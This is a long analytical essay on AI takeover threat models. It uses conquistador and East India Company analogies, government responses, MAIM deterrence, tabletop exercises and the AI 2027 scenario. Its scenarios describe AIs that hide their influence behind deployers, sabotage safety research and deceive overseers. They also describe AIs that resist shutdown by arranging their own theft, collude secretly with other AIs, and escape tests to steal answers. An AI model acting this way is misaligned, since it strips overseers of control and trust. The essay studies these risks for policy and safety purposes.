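Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He fought the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, and then allied with them. According to AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies when the final siege of the Mexica capital, Tenochtitlan, began in May 1521. Roughly one attacker in a hundred was Spanish, so a defender on the causeways would mostly have seen familiar enemies.

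Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, wrote that essay in 2020, and much of the historical argument took place in the replies to it and its sequels. A commenter on his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* cites the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* against treating the people of Mexico as a single side. They belonged to many mutually hostile groups, which looked for allies against one another and tried to balance the strongest local power, which in 1519 was the Mexica. By this account, the Tlaxcalans acted as international relations scholars would expect, and the Spaniards were useful to them as foreign allies against the Mexica.

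Another commenter, in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, draws on Restall and on J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* to argue that Cortés helped local allies bring down a fairly new and very unpopular empire, and did not really conquer Mexico. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, also treats the war partly as a defection from Mexica rule, and warns that Spanish writers, who had good reason to exaggerate their own side's role, recast their imperial project as a just war.

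The years after the siege would have given the Tlaxcalans some grounds for thinking they had judged correctly. Spaniards who could not speak the local languages left most native power structures in place and collected tribute through them. Tlaxcala received favoured status. In lands the Mexica had conquered, one empire had replaced another. But within a generation Spain was extracting great wealth from the Americas, and the Spaniards broke treaties with the allies who had won the war for them. Epidemics killed huge numbers on both sides of the old conflict, leaving the allies less able to object.

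Kokotajlo proposes dating a conquest from when the conquered people lose any realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences arrive decades later. This is close to asking whether a deployer can still reverse what its AI does. By this test, the Tlaxcalans might have lost their independence while they still looked like winners by most visible signs, though it is hard to say when. The commenter who cites *Seven Myths* stresses that direct Spanish control took an extremely long time to establish, and dates the last native rebellion against European control in Mexico to 1933.

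Cortés also claimed to act in another's name, as the representative of a powerful king, but his expedition was illegal, and a Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés defeated this force and recruited the survivors. Mexican rulers who received him as Spain's envoy therefore mistook his plans for those of an empire whose own officials were trying to stop him. This is the closest parallel in either conquest to a disloyal AI that uses its deployer's reputation. But the Crown did eventually gain Mexico, so anyone who had feared Spain rather than Cortés would have been right.

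### Kokotajlo's argument and its critics

Kokotajlo was responding to a view he had heard from other AI researchers, that an AI could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined. His counterexamples were Cortés's campaign, Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca empire and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean. Each man commanded a tiny force with better technology and more experience of such encounters, though neither advantage was overwhelming. In the later talk, Kokotajlo calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A victory brings in allies for the next battle, so the invader never has to fight everybody at once.

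His essay applies this to AI. He imagines a war between ordinary humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers", rather than between humans and robots. The second group wins, and the advisers somehow become the real rulers, with obedient humans to put down rebellions by the others. Outsiders would see one human faction beating another and could mistake the advisers' power for that of the winning humans. However, the "somehow" leaves a large step unexplained. The conquests show how a small group can recruit allies, but Cortés was a commander from the start and did not have to turn advice into command.

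Matthew Barnett objected that disease explains the conquests in the Americas much better than technology or cunning. Smallpox wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command, and in Peru it killed the emperor and helped start a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Barnett argued that if germs were the main cause, the lesson for AI concerns engineered pandemics. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had succeeded without any plague, and that even a tenth of the population would have vastly outnumbered Cortés's force. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people may keep less than a tenth of its strength, because it may stop functioning as a society.

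Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he removed that caveat after writing down predictions and reading several histories. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the smallpox epidemic, and possibly more than 50%, because he had dominated the Mexica capital for months before the disease reached it. This argument is reasonable for Mexico but weaker for Peru. Kokotajlo also graded his own predictions, relying mainly on a nineteenth-century narrative that one commenter considered a poor guide. Some historians, including Restall, doubt that Cortés controlled the capital in those months as fully as he later claimed.

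Other replies gave technology a larger role. One quoted a military historian who thinks that Old World armies had overwhelming advantages in horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations, and that no other ship in the Indian Ocean could reliably beat a Portuguese warship. If that is right, the conquests are weaker evidence of what a slightly superior AI could do.

The emphasis on local initiative changes the argument more than either of these objections. If the Tlaxcalans were pursuing their own war, then a very large coalition defeated the empire, and its smallest member ended up in power. This weakens Kokotajlo's case that a small force can conquer almost by itself. But it adds to the worry about misattribution, because the coalition's other members supplied most of the soldiers and had good reason to think they were in charge.

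### What an AI would lack

By 1803 the East India Company had an army of about 200,000 men. It also had its own flag, coins, courts and diplomats, as the historian William Dalrymple recounts in DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. Nana Fadnavis could send envoys to its generals and count its battalions. Cortés had fewer men, but anyone could tell them from Tlaxcalans. Both groups' interests were also clear, since the traders wanted revenue and the conquistadors wanted gold and land.

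An AI might have no separate flag, treasury or envoy. Its money would sit in the deployer's accounts, and the deployer's staff would sign its treaties. Indian rulers knew of the East India Company and had to decide how dangerous it was, whereas a government watching an AI's deployer would first have to think of looking for another party. This probably makes misattribution more likely with an AI. Even though the Company fought under its own name, the alliance of 1780 against it did not form until about fifteen years after the grant of the diwani. People still make a version of the mistake. Dalrymple observes that we speak of the British conquering India, though a private company did it.

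Writers who use the Company as a warning about AI usually compare it to technology firms. Dalrymple does, and so does the essay by Stanger that StratNews Global's *Code Not Cannons* discusses. The comparison is natural because the firms have offices and lobbyists. But if an AI had gained influence of its own, the firm might be more like the nawab, who received an allowance while the Company governed in his name.

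Having no separate army would also be a weakness for an AI. Clive could consider dropping the nawab because the Company's soldiers would have obeyed him anyway. An AI that worked only through its deployer's people and machines would need those people to keep cooperating after they found out, unless it already controlled enough machines to do without them. Finding out could therefore help the trading company's managers far more than it helped Mir Qasim, who knew whom he was fighting at Buxar and still lost.

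## What happens when rivals act against the deployer

The rulers who allied against the East India Company in 1780 knew whom they were fighting. A government facing a powerful AI system might have to act before it knew who, if anyone, was behind the system's actions. In 2025, RAND, an American policy research organisation, put officials and analysts in a similar position.

### A cyberattack with no known culprit

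*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise RAND began holding in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials or staff and the rest analysts. They played senior members of the US National Security Council, and each group had two hours to agree on advice for the president.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world and started taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

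In every run, the players debated who had launched the attack and whether China was involved. Their preferred response depended heavily on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
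| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Close partner |

The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to help secure the world's computer networks. They therefore also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options:

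- strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

The players also wanted to set up a back channel to China on rogue AI before any crisis, and to be able to identify an agent's origin or owner quickly. Once they knew an AI was responsible, all four groups tried to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

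The AI in this exercise had no deployer, so blame was simpler to assign than it might be in practice. If the agents had acted alone, China had not attacked. In the trading company's case, the company and its AI could both be responsible, and investigators who had established the company's role might not look for the AI's. Tracing the agent to its owner, as the players wanted to do, would lead investigators to the company. The players also learned who was responsible after a week, while a real government might never find out.

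The players' interest in finding the culprit is weak evidence about real governments, because the organisers had invited them to discuss it. Their failure to find a single strategy that suited all the suspects is more informative. Their no-regret options would limit the damage, but the players would still have to choose between confronting China and working with it.

### Would a government blame the wrong country?

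OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted a public argument about the same danger. Robert Wright, an American author, described a path from a misattributed attack to a world war in NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*:

1. A non-state group uses an AI agent to attack an important American target, such as part of the power grid.
2. Influential critics of China blame China on circumstantial evidence.
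3. An unwise president retaliates against Chinese power grids.
4. China hits back, and the conflict escalates to missiles and bombs, possibly nuclear ones.

Wright doesn't expect this in the next year or two but thinks even a small chance of nuclear war justifies a serious effort to reduce it.

Shashank Joshi, the Washington bureau chief of *The Economist*, replied that the United States was unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack. Even if it did, he added, the evidence suggests that retaliation is usually limited and does not keep escalating. An unnamed person whom Wright describes as well known in AI policy also said that officials would not jump to a conclusion if they couldn't tell whether China or a rogue AI had taken down the grid.

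Wright answered that both replies assume a president who appoints capable and truthful intelligence officials and listens to them. Wright calls this assumption "rational actorism" and thinks it does not hold for Donald Trump. Wright also suspects that Americans overestimate how freely Xi Jinping could back down, since Xi may sometimes have to satisfy nationalist opinion in China.

Joshi is probably right about most incidents. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out who was responsible within about ten days of the first intrusion. But they did so by comparing stolen credentials, which an American company and a Chinese one might be much less willing to do during a crisis. AI also makes a very sophisticated attack a less reliable sign that a state was behind it, because a small group, or an AI that nobody is directing, might now have the same skills. Wright's argument about leaders is harder to evaluate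 because it would apply to any crisis with an uncertain culprit, whether or not AI was involved.

In Wright's example, people direct the AI and the victim blames the wrong people. A hypothetical from Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, comes closer to mistaking an AI's act for its deployer's. She told *The Washington Post* that if a Chinese model had broken into Hugging Face, "it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare". Schneier's remark about an international crisis rests on the same hypothetical. In it, the agents would still be escaping a test to steal the answers, and no official would have ordered it.

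Both were giving opinions about something that has not happened, but the prediction is plausible. A Chinese company could explain that its agents had escaped, but a government that had ordered the attack would offer the same excuse, so American officials would learn little from it. The agents' transcripts would be better evidence. OpenAI let outside reviewers read many of its own agents' transcripts, but a Chinese company probably could not do the same for American investigators.

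Reactions in China to the real incident suggest that rivals do not always see a government behind an AI. The newsletter ChinaTalk found that some Chinese media and online commentators quickly presented it as another case of dangerous American AI losing control, while others were more cautious and discussed how Chinese organisations should respond. But OpenAI had already admitted that its agents were responsible, and the incident reflected well on China because Hugging Face had used a Chinese model in its response. An unexplained attack on a Chinese power grid would be more likely to raise suspicions of a foreign government.

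### What each move would do to the AI

Even a restrained government could take measures that do not affect an AI's influence. Suppose a foreign government decides that the trading company is a threat but does not suspect that the AI is steering it. Whether the government's measures restrain the AI depends on how those measures work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) borrows a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial makes an unwanted action likely to fail, for example by arming a country that an enemy might invade. Punishment penalizes the action even if it succeeds, for example through economic sanctions. Punishment works by changing somebody's mind, so it may achieve nothing if the company's leaders cannot control the AI. Denial takes away chips, money or electricity, which the AI needs as much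 as the company does.

| The rival's move | Could it restrain the AI if the rival blames only the leaders? |
|---|---|
| Disabling data centres | Yes, until the company replaces them or moves the AI elsewhere |
| Restricting chips | Yes, but slowly |
| Sanctioning the leaders | Only if they can still overrule the AI |
| Racing to catch up | Only if the competitor controls its own AI |
| Allying with the company | Only if the ally demands access and uses it |

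Disabling data centres has the most direct effect. If the company runs 10,000 copies of its AI and an attack stops 6,000 of them, only 4,000 can keep working, whether the company or the AI was choosing the trades. The AI could still end up with a larger share of the remaining control, even though the attack would look like a complete success from abroad. The company would have to decide which copies to keep, and might drop those that check other copies' work. Managers would also have less time to investigate the AI's proposals during an emergency.

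Chip controls limit the growth of an AI's computing capacity. Suppose the company could double that capacity every year by buying chips, but could increase its effective capacity by only 20% a year through better software. After three years, it would have eight times its original capacity with the chips and about 1.7 times without them. The AI's capacity to do things would be lower by the same proportion, even if the foreign government had never considered that the AI might have aims of its own.

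*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why chips are convenient to control. It reports a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind an AI model and its performance on standard tests, and governments can count and inspect chips, which they cannot do with ideas. The paper proposes licensing every sale of high-end chips, checking that buyers still have them, and designing chips that stop working if someone moves them to a forbidden country. The main purpose of these controls is to keep AI away from terrorists and other dangerous groups, but a limit on chips would also restrain a disloyal AI inside a respectable company.

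However, controls on new chips leave the company with the chips it already has. If it cannot buy more, it has a stronger reason to let its AI look for ways to use them better. The company might then let the AI do more of the research that produces its successor, so the AI could lose computing power but gain influence over its own future.

The effect of sanctions on leaders depends much more on who is in control. Suppose the foreign government freezes the chief executive's bank accounts until the company stops buying up the metal its arms industry needs. An executive who controls the purchases may give in, but one who doesn't may order them to stop and find that they continue. The board could then appoint new managers, who would probably understand less of the business. In the earlier example, the managers understood 10% of decisions for themselves and approved 855 of the AI's proposals without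 being able to judge them. If their replacements understood only 5%, they would approve about 903 without being able to judge them.

Such sanctions might also reveal who is in control, because they give the leaders a strong personal reason to want something the AI may not want, and cases where the two disagree are the most informative. If the executive publicly orders a halt, loses a fortune and still cannot stop the purchases, the foreign government should consider that the executive may have lost control. But its officials might be more likely to conclude that the executive is lying, particularly if they already believe the company is following a plan.

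Of the ways a rival can respond, racing to catch up is the most likely to strengthen an AI that has influence of its own. A foreign government funds a competitor, and to keep up, the competitor gives its own AI the same freedom. Its managers have even less time for checks. If its AI is also misaligned, there are two misaligned systems instead of one. Stealing the first company's AI would save time, but the competitor would then be running a copy of the same misaligned system.

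The race also makes it riskier for the first company to test whether it can manage without the AI. Its managers might have been willing to pause the AI for three months, but with a competitor close behind, they could lose their customers if they did. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who fear losing a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control, potentially "handing the final victory not to any state, but to the AIs themselves".

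Competition can also weaken a disloyal AI. If the second company keeps control of its system and catches up, customers and staff have somewhere else to go, and the first company can withdraw its AI without returning to human traders. This is possible but difficult, because the second company has to avoid the first company's mistake while working faster.

Weaker states may find it attractive to ally with the company instead of balancing against it. Fateh Singh Gaekwar joined the East India Company after its army arrived in his region. A small country today might let the trading company run its ports or collect its taxes in return for investment. The AI would gain money and information, and the country's government would suffer if anyone switched the AI off.

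But an ally can ask for things the company would never give an enemy. It might cooperate only if it can see the company's logs, choose a policy for the managers to reverse, or keep human staff who can run the ports without the AI. A small country with such an agreement could learn more about who controls the company than a powerful rival could by watching from outside. But its officials would have to want to know, and they might prefer not to endanger the investment.

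Knowing who holds the power also helps a government decide when to lift its measures. The chip controls are suitable even if the foreign government imposes them because it wrongly blames the leaders. But it may then lift them when the leaders resign or sign an agreement, even though the AI could be as influential as before.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues base a broader strategy on the threat to disable AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

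They argue that a country building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI may endanger everyone if it doesn't. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project without first working out which will happen. Because each country expects this, it should hesitate to bid for dominance.

Mistaking an AI's power for its deployer's might matter less than it seems, because a rival that feared only the deployer would still attack the computers that a disloyal AI needed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned if it let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, since a loss of control would threaten them too.

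The strategy escalates in steps, starting with spying on developers. A rival could then secretly tamper with training or make chips fail more often, and after that openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes and wider hostilities come last. To keep sabotage from turning into war, the original paper recommends that states explain these steps to one another and build data centres far from cities. It also recommends inspections, partly so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

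Hendrycks and Khoja also write that MAIM does not depend on attributing the sabotage. A developer may fear losing its project even if it would never find out who attacked it. This leaves open whether anyone can tell if the developer or its AI is in control. On that question, MAIM relies on the argument that both possibilities are dangerous.

The argument works best when a project is visibly close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a step that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without human help. The trading company's AI could gain a great deal of influence through contracts, advice and code long before that, and a rival waiting for a recursion would have no reason to act.

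Even in AI development, the threshold may be hard to recognise. MIRI points out that a country could approach it in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled between March and October 2026, and it would have been hard to choose a month in which to object. MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the original paper acknowledges.

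Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. This argument is persuasive for attacks that a government orders, because the government knows when it is approaching the threshold. But a government whose AI was gradually gaining influence might cross the threshold without realising.

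Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined developer. MIRI notes that engineers could resume work from a saved version of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford is sceptical of the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that expensive defences and repeated delays would still slow a bid for dominance, and that a country that accepted them would reveal how determined it was. A delay could also help against a disloyal AI, but only if somebody used the time to investigate the AI.

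Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. But leaders have other things to lose, such as cities and lives if the conflict spreads. A misaligned AI advising them might give these losses no weight and tell them to take the risk. The threat could therefore deter leaders who make their own decisions but have less effect on those who rely on the AI's advice.

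A rival that covertly sabotages a company's AI project might slow it down, but could also unintentionally help a disloyal AI hide from the engineers best placed to discover it. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without faults, so saboteurs could pass off their damage as bad luck. An AI that spoiled a test of its own successor could benefit from the same uncertainty. If the engineers knew that foreign agencies were tampering with their systems, they could readily attribute anything strange their AI did to that tampering.

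MIRI proposes instead to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors could then count equipment without judging anyone's intentions, including the AI's. This version of deterrence seems the least vulnerable to misattribution. MIRI acknowledges that drawing the line there would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

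### What players do in games

Nobody has observed governments trying to stop a superintelligence project, so researchers have turned to games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises what three facilitators learned from 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent, and compete to develop AI that would transform society.

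In quite a few games, the side that had fallen behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Alliances usually formed along national lines. Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often spent most of their turns at the same table planning together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. A real government might likewise treat a company and its home state as one opponent.

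The games also support some of the doubts about chip controls and racing. Interrupting the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and increased mistrust. In about a third of the more recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, including the seizure of its chip factories. Military conflict never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy their AI in a hurry. In almost every game, the facilitators offered the winning team the chance to delay deployment because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

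This counts against the hope that rivals will become more careful as the danger grows. But in the game, dice decided whether the finished AI was safe, and every team played a government or a company. Because no team played the AI, the players had little opportunity to discover that an AI was gaining influence through a company.

The group behind the AI 2027 scenario runs exercises in which one player acts for the AIs. A participant described two of them. In the first, an unusually cautious and competent American government led an international agreement to pause AI development. China could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because these partners feared opposing the United States. The pause held, and the humans won easily. The AIs easily won the second exercise, in which China had the cautious and competent government and considered both an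 AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. China had less computing power and international influence than the United States, and nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and unwilling to compromise.

In the second exercise, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power, yet the AIs still won. By that stage, everyone important had an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited every conflict between humans. The American companies had missed the problem in their safety tests because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. If a real crisis went the same way, disabling data centres could leave fewer AIs running without reducing their influence over important people.

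One exercise is very weak evidence for that. It began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, and one person involved thought China could have bargained harder. The participant who described it was also unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a similar danger in a fictional scenario. A misaligned American AI called Agent-4 expects its developer to shut it down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy. It then allies with the AI that effectively runs China's leading developer. After both countries stop using Agent-4, it releases itself on the internet and offers to help dozens of governments resist American dominance.

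The United States threatens sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4. It also offers to share 15% of its AI computing capacity with countries that let American inspectors check their data centres. Many accept, but more than a dozen refuse, including India, Brazil and Iran. Iran then sends drones to destroy an American company's data centre, hoping to slow an American bid for supremacy. The company's AI, Elara-3, is the only major system on humanity's side.

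In this case, even a strike on computers depends on identifying the right party. Iran's attack takes computing power from the wrong AI, while Iran relies on Agent-4 for help. The analysis of the trading company avoided this difficulty by assuming that the company the foreign government feared was also the one with the disloyal AI. If governments choose targets by which country is strongest, they may sometimes weaken the AI that could have helped them.

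The three AIs eventually negotiate with one another. Their governments sign a public arms control treaty that slows AI development, while the AIs privately agree to divide up the resources of space. Only Elara-3 tells its government about this agreement. Other governments believe they have restrained the United States, but they have also unknowingly approved a settlement between the AIs.

The scenario uses the version in which the deal holds, partly because that was easier to model than a war. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, thought the events were a bit too fast and too optimistic. He still took them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's exercises. But the same people design the exercises and write the scenarios, so both may reflect the same assumptions about how capable and persuasive AI will be.

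Games like these are useful for revealing choices that people had not realised they would face. RAND's players, for example, found that they could not prepare for war with China and also cooperate with it. But the games cannot be used to estimate how likely any outcome is, because their designers decide what the AI can do and players risk nothing by starting a war. The findings from *Intelligence Rising* are also its facilitators' own impressions of games they ran.

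A more direct test of misattribution would let one player secretly steer a company as its AI, without telling the other teams that such a player existed. As the company grew, its rivals would have to decide how to respond, and researchers could see whether any of them first asked who was running it.

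## Why a home government might protect the AI as a national asset

While foreign governments try to weaken the trading company, its home state may be protecting it. The home state can find out who controls the company more easily than any rival can, because it can demand documents and question the managers under oath. It may also have more to lose by finding out. Suppose an official reports that the managers have probably lost control of the AI, but the official cannot prove it. The government could order the company to stop using the system during an investigation, or let it carry on.

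Let p be the probability, in officials' judgement, that the AI is out of control. Let L be the loss if it is and nobody stops it, and C the cost of a pause. If a pause would prevent the whole loss, it is worth ordering when:

pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

Four developments could make a pause less likely:

1. The government commits public money and prestige to the system.
2. Its agencies come to depend on the system.
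3. A foreign rival makes any pause look like surrender.
4. The government learns about the AI mostly from its developer.

Money, dependence and rivalry all raise C. The table uses invented figures, with L fixed at 100.

| Situation | Cost of a pause | Officials should pause if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary private company | 5 | 5% |
| The government has also funded and praised it | 10 | 10% |
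| Agencies also depend on its AI | 20 | 20% |
| A foreign rival is also close behind | 40 | 40% |

Officials who put p at 30% would order a pause in every situation except the last. If the developer's reassurances lowered their estimate to 15%, they would also let the company continue once agencies depended on its AI, even if they were honest and sensible.

Misattribution can make this worse. Officials who think the managers hold all the power may set L too low, because a government can prosecute or replace a manager. If they set L at 50 instead of 100, every threshold in the table doubles.

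### What would break each step

Ministers who approved public backing for an AI system would find it embarrassing to pause it. But a new government could blame its predecessor, and a government that had funded several developers could more easily give up one of them. Funding can also give officials leverage over the company if they make it conditional on access to the company's records.

Dependence is already visible in the United States. In February 2026, the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Two months later, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which the Pentagon oversees, was using Anthropic's most powerful model anyway. The military was broadening its use of Anthropic's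 tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the NSA was pushing to adopt AI faster. An equally good system from another supplier would weaken this dependence, as would regular practice working without AI.

A rival matters less if it is years behind, or if each country can verify that the other has slowed down too. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Officials might also decide that a lead in AI is worth little if they cannot control the AI.

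Independent testing would reduce the government's reliance on the developer. The US government has a unit for this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2026 that the White House had curbed it. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) defends the unit as a resource that leading AI companies trust. Whistleblowers and competitors can also tell a government what a developer would rather keep quiet, though competitors have their own motives.

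### The FlowGPT exercises

Senior European officials have practised this kind of decision. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in a programme with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet.

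In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. To act against the developer, the players would have had to admit a governance failure and accept the political and economic consequences of opposing a strategic asset. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they relied on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and might have biased.

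In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. This made the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer much less useful, because criminals could download the other model and run it themselves. A cabinet could reasonably question whether to damage its own national champion when the attacks would continue anyway.

The exercises support the steps about prestige and information. With both in mind, the players wanted independent technical expertise, agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, and regular information from developers, which they thought governments could obtain through funding and procurement.

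However, the danger in these exercises was misuse by criminals, who chose the targets. FlowGPT had no aims of its own. If the players had suspected that FlowGPT was deceiving its developer, they would have had even less reason to rely on the developer's assessments. They might also have been more willing to shut it down, since it was not really serving them. The exercises show that officials see the downsides of acting against a national champion, but they don't show that officials would protect a disloyal AI.

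### The decision in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which all four steps happen to a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The US defence department begins buying its services. OpenBrain keeps officials informed, partly because the executive branch is almost the only body that can stop it. The President's advisers argue against nationalising the company, saying this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". China then steals one of OpenBrain's models, which heightens the sense of a race. By July 2027, other American companies want rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but the President's support for it is too strong for them to succeed.

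In August the President asks whether the AIs are entirely on America's side. OpenBrain replies that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient. The White House believes it must keep developing AI or lose catastrophically to China. It plans to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors if necessary, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue.

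Signs of misalignment appear in September. OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, does most of the company's research under the supervision of an older one, Agent-3. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover even when its task gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3. But each finding could have an innocent explanation, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

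In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government, which also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The government considers replacing the chief executive, which would have left Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity, but drops the idea after employees protest.

In *AI 2027*, concerned researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on Agent-4, which may be misaligned. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up America's lead. The scenario then divides into two endings.

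In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 learns what evidence would make the committee trust it and supplies that evidence. China's leader, frightened by both the American lead and the case that the AI is misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and the President agrees to continue.

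Within a few months, most senior officials rely on Agent-5's advice. Losing it would feel to them like losing their laptop and being abandoned by their best friend. A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial and others dismiss them as conspiracy theorists. The American and Chinese AIs later arrange a peace treaty that secretly serves their own goals, and in 2030 the AI that succeeds them kills almost everyone.

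In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies, and persuade the company to shut Agent-4 down. The government keeps supporting OpenBrain and arranges for it to buy most of its American competitors' computing power. So a state can protect a national champion without protecting its AI, as long as someone distinguishes between the two.

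### What the scenario assumes and what it argues

Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that Agent-4 is misaligned, that one American company is well ahead of the others, that a Chinese company is close behind, and that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. They defend some of these assumptions in separate forecasts, but the story itself cannot be evidence for any of them.

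The summary of AI 2027 predicts that an international race would lead to cutting corners on safety. It also points out that the company leaders and defence officials deciding whether to slow the research would lose a lot of power if they did. Secrecy would leave few outsiders able to object. These claims about how people would behave are plausible even if AI progresses more slowly, but they are less convincing without a close foreign rival.

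*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Its writers aimed for predictive accuracy and wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They added the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control. They think slowing down is the better choice, but the scenario does not recommend everything that follows from it. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for such AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

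In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project dropped the assumption of one dominant company and gave OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. This weakens the third step. A government could abandon OpenBrain's AI, turn to a competitor and still be ahead of China, as long as the competitor's AI was not also misaligned.

In *AI 2027*, the government asks about Agent-4 and receives a warning, but in the race ending it decides that the warning isn't strong enough. Correctly identifying a possible threat may therefore achieve little if officials demand proof before they accept the drawbacks of acting.

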